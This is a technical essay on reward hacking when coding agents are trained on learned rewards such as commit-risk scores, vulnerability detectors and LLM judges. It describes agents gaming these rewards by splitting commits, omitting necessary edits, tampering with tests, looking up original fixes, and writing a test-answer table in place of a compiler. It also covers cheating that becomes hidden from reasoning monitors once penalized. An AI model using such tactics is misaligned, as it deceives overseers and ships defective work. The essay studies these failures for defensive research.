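Researchers still use gold models, as in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026). Others have found the same rise and fall with different rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to answer medical and science questions, with rewards from a language model that checked each answer against a list of criteria. With a weak checker, the policy's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with a stronger checker the score was still rising at the end of training.

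Before training, the weak checker agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of the medical criteria, and the strong one on 92%. Among the criteria that the weak checker newly marked as met, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, which supports the earlier finding on policy size. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a similar run's true score on unfamiliar medical questions peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while its reward score climbed to 72%.

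The decline isn't inevitable, though. A proxy that is always wrong by the same amount ranks every answer correctly, so selecting on it does no harm (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible curves for true quality, which can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

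Best-of-n depends on how accurate the proxy is for the answers it scores highest. The highest-scoring of 64 answers has a 96% chance of being in the top 5% of the proxy's ranking, compared with 34% for the highest-scoring of eight. Khalaf and colleagues built a proxy that matched the true reward except among its top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5%, a more cautious selection rule produced about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from about n = 50. For a risk score, the equivalent of the top-scoring answers is the commits it rates safest. Kamei and colleagues found that their models were especially likely to miss defects in changes that touched few files.

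Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a model will work as a reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause, and a follow-up with a different model as the reference was inconclusive. Still, the risk model with the highest AUC may not make the best reward.

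### Comparing attempts at the same task

The basic mechanism should also apply to commits, because it doesn't depend on whether the output is prose or code. A risk model, like a preference model, learns from a limited set of labels and makes mistakes, and optimization favors outputs that the model wrongly rates as good. But α and β, which determine the position of the peak, have to be measured again for each kind of reward.

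A preference label compares two answers to the same prompt, as training does. Defect labels don't provide this comparison, because a project's history contains only one version of each change. A risk model may therefore have learned mainly to recognize hard tasks.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found that a proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs of familiar answers. An AUC of 0.81 for a risk model looks similar but is not directly comparable, because the pairs it is computed from usually come from different tasks.

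The proxy's agreement with the gold model fell to 58.10% on unfamiliar answers, not much better than guessing. Dai and colleagues counted an answer as unfamiliar if it contained a word or word fragment that the reward model's training data didn't support at that point in the text. Such answers became more common as training went on. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy learned from answers written by the initial policy, so optimization began with answers like those in the proxy's training data. With a risk model fitted to human developers' commits, even the agent's first attempts could be unlike the training data. The early period in which true quality improves could then be short or missing.

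### Errors that more data won't remove

Preference labels are noisy too, but the experiments mostly added random noise. Aouad and colleagues randomly changed about a third of their labels, and the same law still fit well. Khalaf and colleagues tested proxies with 25% of the labels wrong. With enough data, random errors tend to cancel out.

SZZ's errors are systematic, because it tends to label commits as safe when they break files they didn't change. Training on more SZZ labels would make a model more confident that incomplete changes are safe. A preference model can also learn a consistent mistake from its labelers, but an agent that learns to leave out necessary edits would be making more of the changes that SZZ mislabels.

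Defect data may also contain less information than its size suggests, because almost all the labels are the same. In Meta's test data, 305 of about 181,000 diffs caused incidents, so the labels together hold at most about 3,200 bits, the amount in 3,200 evenly balanced comparisons. Proxies in the 2022 experiments needed about 2,000 comparisons to do noticeably better than chance. A model already trained on a lot of code might need fewer labels, but a company can't assume that 181,000 diffs are plenty.

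### Long answers and short commits

The two cases are probably most alike in their size bias. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimized policies wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better. Mahmoud and colleagues saw something similar with their strong checker. Their policy's answers became more complete according to the criteria, but judges who didn't use the criteria preferred the untrained model's answers. The trained model's answers were less concise and less often correct.

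Most risk scores instead favor less code, which limits the damage in one respect. An answer can always get longer, but a commit can't shrink below zero lines, and passing the tests usually requires some code. An agent that has cut a fix from thirty lines to three has little to gain from cutting it further.

A coding agent can remove this limit by splitting a change into separate commits, if the reward averages their risks. A policy that writes one answer cannot do this, because the proxy scores the whole answer at once. The agent's control over what counts as one scored item is probably the main reason the defect case is worse.

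The KL divergence is also a poor warning sign because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a small, well-aimed change can alter a policy's behavior substantially without adding much divergence. If a policy starts always doing something it used to do with probability q, and nothing else about its behavior changes, it diverges from the original policy by −ln q nats. An agent that splits its work in 5% of tasks could therefore learn to split every time with a divergence of 3.0 nats, slightly less than the formula gives for best-of-64.

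An agent that learned only to split finished changes wouldn't produce the usual fall in quality. Its score would improve while the true defect rate stayed flat, so a team watching for that fall would see nothing wrong. An agent that forced a four-file fix into one file would be more likely to lower quality.

### Finding the peak without a gold score

Gao and colleagues could find the peak because the gold model scored any answer immediately. For a risk-score reward, the equivalent would be the true defect rate at each stage of training. A team would need about 11,000 finished tasks from each of two policies to distinguish a 7% defect rate from an 8% one at the usual statistical standards. It would then have to wait for the defects to appear, and the training run would be over by then.

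The delay also weakens one of the more successful remedies. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeatedly collected gold labels for the newest policy's answers, retrained the proxy on all the labels, and optimized again from the original policy. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats. In later rounds it stayed positive. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

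Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns of this kind. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd ln k, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two. A gold model can label each new set of answers immediately, but defects take time to appear. With the 90-day waiting period that Cabral and colleagues used for defect labels, three rounds of new labels would take nine months, and the labels would still miss many of the defects.

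Training the same policy for longer isn't a safe alternative to restarting from the original one. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, policies that had already overoptimized often failed to recover, even with a better proxy reward.

The gold score is also imperfect, because it too comes from a model. Gao and colleagues note that their design does not capture any difference between the gold model and what people want. In the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the gold model matched readers' votes on 79% of story pairs. A real defect is better evidence than a gold score, once someone has found it and traced it to the change that caused it.

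### Tests keep part of the reward honest

The defect case may be milder because a coding agent also has to pass tests. In the preference experiments, the proxy supplied the entire reward, so a bad output could earn a high reward just by scoring well on the proxy. With the reward T − λs, any passing patch (T = 1) earns more than any failing one (T = 0) as long as λ is below 1. The agent therefore can't make up for broken code by making it look safe, unless it also finds a way to cheat the tests.

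This protection covers only what the tests check. Defects that surface months later are mostly ones that the tests missed, so the risk score is the only part of the reward that could discourage them. Once every attempt at the sales tax bug passes the invoice test, only the risk scores affect the GRPO update, which would probably favor the special case in the invoice file over the full fix.

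## What the training of coding agents shows

No published training run shows whether an agent would learn to prefer the special case to the full fix. But researchers have trained coding models using other learned judgments of code as the reward, such as whether it contains a security hole or whether a patch will pass its tests. They could usually check the resulting code without relying on the reward.

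### A vulnerability detector as the reward

The closest published case to a commit-risk reward is SecCoderX. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) first trained a detector, an 8-billion-parameter language model that predicts whether a piece of code contains a particular type of vulnerability. They then used GRPO to train three code models on tasks that tend to invite such vulnerabilities, with the detector's prediction in the reward. Like a commit-risk model, the detector learned from labeled past code and makes its predictions without running any code.

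An empty file has no vulnerabilities, so a model rewarded only for satisfying the detector could simply stop writing code. Unit tests for every task would have cost too much. Wu and colleagues instead compared each answer with one that the same model had written before training, and used this reward:

R = F + V + L + V · L · (1 + A)

F is 1 if the answer is formatted as a code block. V is 2 if the detector finds no vulnerability and 0 if it finds one. L is 1 if the answer is at most 30% shorter or at most 50% longer than the earlier one, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% shorter or longer. A ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two programs are in structure. The values of A in this table are illustrative.

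| Answer | V | L | A | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged secure, similar length | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Judged vulnerable, similar length | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Judged secure, 40% shorter | 2 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Judged secure, almost empty | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |

This protection makes emptying the file the worst choice. But it also rewards a model less for removing a vulnerability by deleting 40% of the code than for leaving the vulnerability in, even if the deleted code was useless.

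Wu and colleagues then tested the models on two security benchmarks that were not used in the reward. The last column of the next table weights each secure answer by the share of its unit tests that pass.

| Model | CyberSecEval, secure | CWEval, secure | CWEval, secure and working |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 64.5% → 73.6% | 23.5% → 24.4% | 19.0% → 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 62.4% → 68.7% | 32.8% → 42.0% | 30.4% → 34.3% |
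| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.5% → 69.4% | 33.6% → 38.7% | 32.9% → 34.3% |

All three models improved clearly on CyberSecEval, but their CWEval results were mixed. CWEval appears to have 119 tasks, because its security figures are all multiples of 1/119. If so, the three models gained 1, 11 and 6 secure answers. The two Qwen models passed slightly fewer of its unit tests after training.

This is still the best evidence that a learned judgment of code can improve the code itself. ProSec, an earlier method that trains on preferences between answers, had less encouraging results. It raised the 3B model's security rate on CyberSecEval to 71.7% but lowered its score for working code from 45.6% to 22.7%.

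The gain depended heavily on the length term. Averaged over both benchmarks, the 7B Qwen model went from 47.6% secure answers to 54.0%. When Wu and colleagues removed the length term, it reached only 48.3%, although the detector's verdict was still part of the reward. The model's score for working code rose slightly, so it wasn't producing empty files. Wu and colleagues suspect that without the length term, its answers moved too far from the original ones for it to find good fixes. It may also have found insecure code that the detector classified as secure. If the detector's verdicts kept improving during that run while the benchmark results didn't, this would be a clear case of overoptimization.

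Across four test sets, the detector caught 81% of the vulnerable code with a precision of 59%. Datasets of this kind usually pair each vulnerable function with its patched version. If these four did, the detector also flagged more than half of the safe functions. Its verdicts were still useful, perhaps because many of its errors were random enough to cancel out, unlike SZZ's errors.

The length term would also be harder to carry over. In the sales tax example, if the untrained agent's fix changes 40 lines in four files, the term would penalize a ten-line special case for being 75% shorter. But if the untrained agent already writes the special case, the term would penalize the full fix for being four times as long.

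### Two judges that select equally well

An experiment with coding agents suggests that testing a new risk score on patch selection isn't enough to decide whether to train on it. A team might start with this test because selection takes little compute, and train on the score only if it picks good patches.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that read the full record of an agent's attempt at a bug, including the patch, and estimate the probability that the patch passes the tests. Picking the attempt with the highest score improved the share of bugs fixed by similar amounts with two early versions of the model, 4.7% and 4.5% respectively. But when the scores were used as training rewards, the agent trained on the first version improved steadily, while training on the second became unstable and collapsed.

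Training uses the scores of all sixteen attempts, while selection only needs the top-scoring attempt to be good. A scoring model that ranks the other fifteen badly therefore harms training even when it selects well. The model that worked in training had an AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.669 for the one that failed. It was also much better calibrated, with predictions that differed from the actual success rate by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 21 for the other model.

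Shum and colleagues argue that calibration matters in its own right, because a score that doesn't match the true probability of success biases each update. Their derivation uses the raw score as the reward, but their training method, like GRPO, uses only the differences in score between attempts at the same bug. A score that was too high by the same amount for every attempt would therefore do no harm. The damage more likely came from errors that differed between attempts. In the examples they plot, the failed scoring model often gave high scores to unsuccessful attempts and low scores to successful ones. The two scoring models also learned from different mixtures of data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of calibration from that of ranking.

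A larger comparison used a reward model trained on about 100,000 attempts. Under the combined reward, a patch that passes the tests gets 1 plus its learned score, and a finished patch that fails gets only the score. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved after training.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and learned score | 22.4 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
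| Learned score only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated learned score | 12.0 | 21.0 | 15.0 |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python projects, training with the combined reward reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The runs lasted about a hundred updates and had no KL penalty. A good learned score therefore doesn't have to collapse under training, at least in runs of that length, and it can be about as useful as the tests it imitates.

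A commit-risk model would start from a weaker position than the reward model of Shum and colleagues, which learned from agents' own attempts, often several at the same bug, and got its labels immediately from test results. A risk model usually has neither advantage. Shum and colleagues also measured success by tests, so their gains provide little evidence about the defects that tests miss.

With fewer than 5,000 training attempts, choosing among more candidates could lower the share of bugs fixed, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a bad attempt with a very high score. Best-of-n experiments with gold models show the same decline, but here it was measured with real tests.

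Unbalanced data made calibration worse. For one agent, the average calibration gap was 8 points when the training data had two successes for every failure, and 35 points when it had eight failures for every success. The AUC fell only from 0.805 to 0.778 between the same two datasets. Defect data can be far more unbalanced than this, as it is at Meta.

### A reward that penalizes large edits

One recent program-repair system has a preference for small changes built into its reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BOOSTAPR*, had a model write four patches for each bug and ran the tests on them. They gave each patch a target score:

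target = test reward − γ · min(η · size, cap)

The test reward combines whether the patch applies to the code and what share of the tests pass. η and γ set how heavily edit size counts, and the cap limits the penalty. Li and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict this target from the patch alone, and used its predictions to train the repair model. The resulting reward resembles T − λs, with edit size in place of risk.

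The repair model solved 17.8% of SWE-bench Verified at the start, 23.4% after imitating successful repairs, and 38.3% after training on the learned reward. A second reward model, which assigns credit to individual groups of edited lines, raised this to 40.7%. So large gains in correctness are possible with a mild penalty on patch size. Li and colleagues tested several variations of their method, such as changing the reward model's input and how it shares out credit, but these tests don't isolate the size penalty. It is therefore unknown whether the penalty contributed to the gains, whether it made patches smaller, and whether smaller patches were any better.

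The individual repairs they describe give mixed evidence about the penalty's effect. One successful patch has only four lines. Another is equivalent to the human fix but includes an extra comment, so training with the penalty hadn't eliminated every unnecessary line. In one failure, the model corrected Matplotlib's `colorbar.py` but didn't make the matching change that `figure.py` needed. A reward for small edits would encourage this mistake. But Li and colleagues blame the bug report, which contained no hint of the second file, and a model trained without the penalty might have missed it too.

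Li and colleagues also found that the reward model worked better with less context. The repair model solved 40.7% of the benchmark when the reward model was given only the patch, 39.4% when it was also given the bug report, and 38.9% with the full context. They suspect that a reward model with more context learns to recognize easy bugs and scores their patches highly regardless of quality.

Hiding the task prevents this shortcut, but a reward model given only the patch can't detect whether part of the task is unfinished.

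### A judge that favors long code

*SWE-RM* and *BOOSTAPR* judge code by whether it passes tests. Tests are less useful for web pages, which also have to look right and respond properly to clicks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes training a model to write web pages with three kinds of automated judge. Two static judges scored screenshots of the page, one of them along with the source code. The third carried out a planned series of clicks and other actions in a live browser and scored what happened.

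With the static judges, the model learned to raise its scores by writing ever longer style sheets and scripts. With the interactive judge, its code length stayed stable and it did better on test tasks. This is probably the clearest published example of a coding model exploiting a size bias in a learned judge. A risk score is also a static judge, since it never runs the code.

Standard checks on the static approach gave little warning. The Qwen Team ranked eight models using a static judge with a detailed checklist, then compared the rankings with ones based on human judgments. The rank correlations were between 0.81 and 0.905, and different judge models agreed closely with each other. But when comparing two individual pages, the judges agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, which is low even if ties count as a third possible answer. Reinforcement learning depends on individual comparisons,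 so a risk model with a good AUC could have the same weakness.

### Cheating on the tests

Writing a longer style sheet to raise a judge's score breaks no rules. Agents also get undeserved rewards by tampering, for example by editing the tests, altering the script that runs them, or finding the original fix online. Tampering is visible in the agent's commands, but exploiting a learned score isn't, because the agent only writes code. The record of the sales tax repair would show an agent editing the invoice file, running the test and stopping, as it would for an honest repair of a one-file bug.

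The Qwen Team removed later commits from the project history in its training tasks and, where possible, cut off the network, then measured how often attempts that cheated still passed. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed 47% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Attempts that retrieved the existing solution made up only 4% of the total but passed 72% of the time. These are correlations, and agents may tamper more often when a task is hard. Still, they suggest that the team's measures had made tampering ineffective but hadn't stopped agents from looking up answers.

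The Qwen Team responded by adding a quality judge and a behavior monitor. The judge removed tasks whose instructions were unclear or didn't match their tests. The monitor checked each attempt's commands, network use and edits for suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request, and penalized attempts that contained them. The team kept adding patterns as the agent found new shortcuts.

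The next table compares results from training with and without the monitor, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

| Share of tasks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored agent has a lower raw pass rate, so a team that looked only at the tests would have chosen the unmonitored agent, which cheated on more than a quarter of the tasks. In the unmonitored run, the pass rate could stay high late in training while the share of honest solutions dropped sharply, similar to the overoptimization curves in experiments with gold models.

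However, the same monitor determined both the training penalty and what counted as cheating, so an agent that had learned to evade it would be counted as honest. Because honest solutions rose by 20 points, evasion is unlikely to explain most of the change, unless the agent had found many shortcuts that the monitor couldn't recognize. The monitor also wouldn't stop an agent from gaming a risk score, because splitting a commit or leaving out a file requires no suspicious command.

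Google found that penalizing visible signs of cheating reduced the signs but did not stop the cheating. In October 2026 it published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) and a longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A passage of the report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the training pressure also acted on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features track cheating itself, the amount of unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled.

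In a comparable run where the reward no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. The Qwen monitor is less exposed to this problem because it checks actions, and an agent can't look up a solution online without accessing the network. A commit-risk score is more exposed because most of what it measures is only a sign of danger.

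An agent can also pass tests without tampering with them or solving the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the features in ways the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query.

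Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but many programs failed the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates grew with the size of the task. In the worst tenth of runs it widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of the test inputs and their expected outputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong, since an agent that tries and fails to make two features work together also widens it. The memorized table is a clear case, though, and a risk score might encourage that kind of cheating. A real compiler would probably need more code, so a score that favors short commits could give the table a higher reward.

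Current agents vary widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rate as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 8.0% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

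The low rates are encouraging for the part of a reward that comes from tests, because they show that capable agents don't have to cheat habitually. They are weaker evidence about a risk score, because Gray Swan tests finished models, while the habits that matter here would develop during training on the score. And an agent that makes its commits smaller because smaller commits earn more reward is doing what it was trained to do, so a test for cheating could easily give it a perfect result.

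## Tests of ensembles and KL penalties

An agent that learns to prefer the special case to the full fix is exploiting a mistake in one risk model and moving away from how it wrote patches before training. Teams that train on learned rewards commonly use an ensemble against the first problem and a KL penalty against the second. An ensemble combines several scoring models into one reward, so a mistake in one counts for less. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Nobody appears to have published a test of either with a commit-risk score, but researchers have tested both on rewards for written answers, often with a gold model to measure true quality.

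### Combining several risk scores

Suppose k reward models give an answer the rewards R₁ to Rₖ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine them:

Mean: (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k

Worst case: the lowest of the Rᵢ

Variance-penalized: mean − w · (variance of the Rᵢ)

A higher risk score is worse, so the worst case is the ensemble's highest score, and the penalty adds the variance instead of subtracting it. For example, suppose three predictors score two patches for the sales tax bug. The first relies on the number of files changed and rates the special case as very safe. The other two take the rest of the project as input and give it a higher risk score because the same calculation appears in three other files.

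| | Full fix | Special case | Preferred patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risks | 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 | 0.02, 0.26, 0.29 | |
| Mean | 0.22 | 0.19 | special case |
| Highest risk | 0.24 | 0.29 | full fix |
| Mean plus 5 × variance | 0.22 | 0.26 | full fix |

With the mean, one badly wrong predictor determines the result. In this example, the variance penalty prevents this only if w is above about 2, because the variances of probabilities are small. With w at 0.5, the value that worked best in the best-of-n tests of Coste and colleagues, the special case would still get the best score.

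Using the worst-case score gives the right answer here without any tuning, but the predictors must use the same scale. DeepJIT's raw predictions are usually much too high and LApredict's are not, so a worst-case ensemble of the two would amount to DeepJIT alone. Rescaling each predictor's output first would mostly fix this.

If all three predictors relied on the number of files, they might assign risks of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 to the special case. It would then rank first under all three rules.

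### Five models that differ only by chance

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with openly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same comparisons and differing only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In half of the tests, the team gave a quarter of the comparisons the wrong label to imitate disagreement among human raters.

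In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never declined under the worst-case and variance-penalized rules, but it did decline under the mean when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two conservative rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). The combination didn't noticeably reduce performance. With a single proxy, eliminating overoptimization took a penalty 20 times as large, and the final gold score was lower.

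Disagreement among the five proxies helps explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Without the penalty, the policy moved toward answers that some proxies scored too highly and others didn't, which is a kind of error an ensemble can detect.

But the wrong labels in this experiment were random, while SZZ's wrong labels follow a pattern. Five predictors trained on SZZ labels with different seeds would all learn that pattern, so their predictions would probably agree even where the labels are wrong.

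### Mistakes that every member makes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tried to make the ensemble members differ more from one another. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models per size for each task. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that agree with their source.

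The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. But on the Reddit and assistant tasks, when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Similar test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two models will reward the same behavior.

For the Reddit task, the table shows how often the selected summary beat the original policy's summary, according to a larger reward model.

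| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the reward kept rising. This happened most with single models and least with ensembles whose members had different pretraining. A second judge revealed more of these declines than the first, which had been trained on the same preference data as the reward models. A team that trained an agent on one SZZ-based risk model and checked it with another would probably miss problems for the same reason.

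Even the more diverse ensembles shared some errors. After training, the assistant gave about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied long passages from the posts. Summaries rewarded for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of each ensemble rewarded these changes.

The factual summaries are the closest parallel to a commit-risk score. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, just as a commit that changes fewer lines has fewer chances to contain a bug, but either may leave out something somebody needed. Ensembles helped relatively little on this task, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspect this is because all the reward models gave good scores to the same simple strategy of writing less.

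They attribute the shared errors to how ensembles measure uncertainty. Members tend to disagree about borderline cases like those in the training data, but far from that data they may all extrapolate in the same direction. In the Reddit data, people preferred slightly longer summaries. All the models learned to score longer summaries higher, and they kept doing so for summaries much longer than any they had trained on.

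Combining models from different companies doesn't solve this either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve math problems, using the average score from four evaluators in the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. One evaluator was the model being trained, which may have made the panel easier to exploit.

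### How many predictors an ensemble is worth

The benefit of an ensemble depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J judges whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error of their mean score has the variance

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The variance of the summed errors has J terms of σ², one for each judge, and J(J − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by J² gives the formula for the variance of the mean error. With J independent judges, that variance would be σ²/J, so J correlated judges reduce it only as much as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones would.

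Five risk predictors with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 5/4.2, or 1.19, independent predictors. With a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to 5/1.8, or 2.78. As the number of predictors J grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so even a thousand predictors with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to no more than 1.25 independent ones.

Afrin and Shihab also calculate how far selection can exploit the remaining error. An agent makes K attempts, and a selector keeps the one with the best mean score. That score overstates the attempt's true quality by some amount. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and leaving aside any error that is the same for every attempt at the task, the expected overstatement is at most

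√(2v ln K)

where v is the variance of the mean error. Suppose each predictor's error has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, so σ = 0.1.

| Predictors | v | Limit for 8 attempts | Limit for 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0100 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Five, correlation 0.8 | 0.0084 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Five, correlation 0.2 | 0.0036 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The limit grows slowly with the number of attempts, rising 41% as attempts increase from eight to 64. But the five highly correlated predictors hardly lower it. A team could make about 12 attempts with them, or about 320 with the less correlated predictors, before reaching the limit for eight attempts with one predictor.

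These limits hold only if the errors keep the same distribution among the attempts that the search considers. Afrin and Shihab warn that training can break this condition, because the policy changes in response to the scores.

They also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. Suppose five predictors all give a group of one-file fixes a risk of 5%. The true risk could be 5%, or it could be 15% with every predictor ten points too low. The scores are the same in both cases, and so is anything calculated from them. In general, adding any quantity to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged. Only outside evidence, such as defects found later, can distinguish the two cases.

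Agreement among the predictors isn't reassuring either. Suppose J predictors share the same scale, and their errors have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ. The expected variance among their scores for an attempt is then σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, and this disagreement plus the error variance of their mean equals σ². With five predictors, a correlation of 0.8 gives a disagreement of 0.16σ² and an error variance of 0.84σ², while a correlation of 0.2 gives 0.64σ² and 0.36σ². So if two panels have equally accurate members, the panel that agrees more has the less accurate mean.

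The correlations can be high in practice. In one test by Afrin and Shihab, a panel of four judges, from a pool that covered three model families, was worth about 1.5 independent judges. The true number may be higher, because they measured errors against another judge, and that judge's own mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

A second test used math problems, whose answers could be checked exactly. Panels of five judges and single judges chose among 32 solutions to each problem, and the panels picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often. None of the more elaborate ways to combine the judges' scores did detectably better than the plain mean, but the test could easily have missed small differences because the model that wrote the solutions was right only 3% of the time. Coste and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the conservative rules, but they selected from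 thousands of answers. For a team that picks from eight patches, which predictors it uses probably matters more than how it combines their scores.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a more optimistic result for ensembles of reward models without a common bias. As the number of models n grows, the trained policy's true reward approaches the best achievable, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The paper also notes that ensemble members often start from the same base model and may develop the same errors, which averaging can't remove.

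### Which risk predictors would disagree

Five risk predictors trained on the same SZZ labels would probably have highly correlated errors where it matters most. They would all learn from the same false "clean" labels for incomplete changes, and most would rely heavily on the size of the change. None would have been trained on commits that an agent had shortened just to improve its score.

If the reward averages over commits, no ensemble rule prevents the agent from raising its reward by splitting a change into smaller commits. Splitting improves the average score from every predictor that associates size with risk, so it also improves the ensemble's mean and worst-case scores, and usually its variance-penalized score.

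A more useful panel would combine predictors with different labels and different inputs. A model trained on Meta's incident labels wouldn't repeat SZZ's tracing errors. A model that uses a graph of the whole project, like KG-Commit, could detect that an unedited file still refers to an old name, though it would learn to ignore this if its labels came from SZZ. Test-coverage metrics like those in *TraceJIT* can show when a short edit makes the program take a different branch. Prime Video's model performed just as well without its size features, so it might still flag a dangerous commit that an agent had made short.

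Older work on defect prediction supports combining different kinds of predictors. *Revisiting Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* (2019) compared predictors trained on labeled data from other projects with unsupervised predictors, which use no labels. Predictors disagreed more often about which modules were defective when they were of different kinds than when they were of the same kind. An unsupervised predictor can't inherit mistakes from SZZ's labels, but it still relies on metrics that an agent can change, so it would be a weak defense by itself.

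A team could also measure how often its candidate predictors disagree. *Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (2026) calculates how often two classifiers predict different labels and uses the result to leave out near-duplicate classifiers. For a reward, the team should compare predictions on an agent's attempts at the same task, because the reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues seemed interchangeable until they were used to choose among a policy's answers. Even then, frequent disagreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake. Two predictors could disagree about a third of all commits and still both underrate the risk of an incomplete fix.

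### How a KL penalty treats good and bad habits

A KL penalty needs only one risk model. The policy π maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image-generating models, gives the standard solution. The best policy produces an output x with probability

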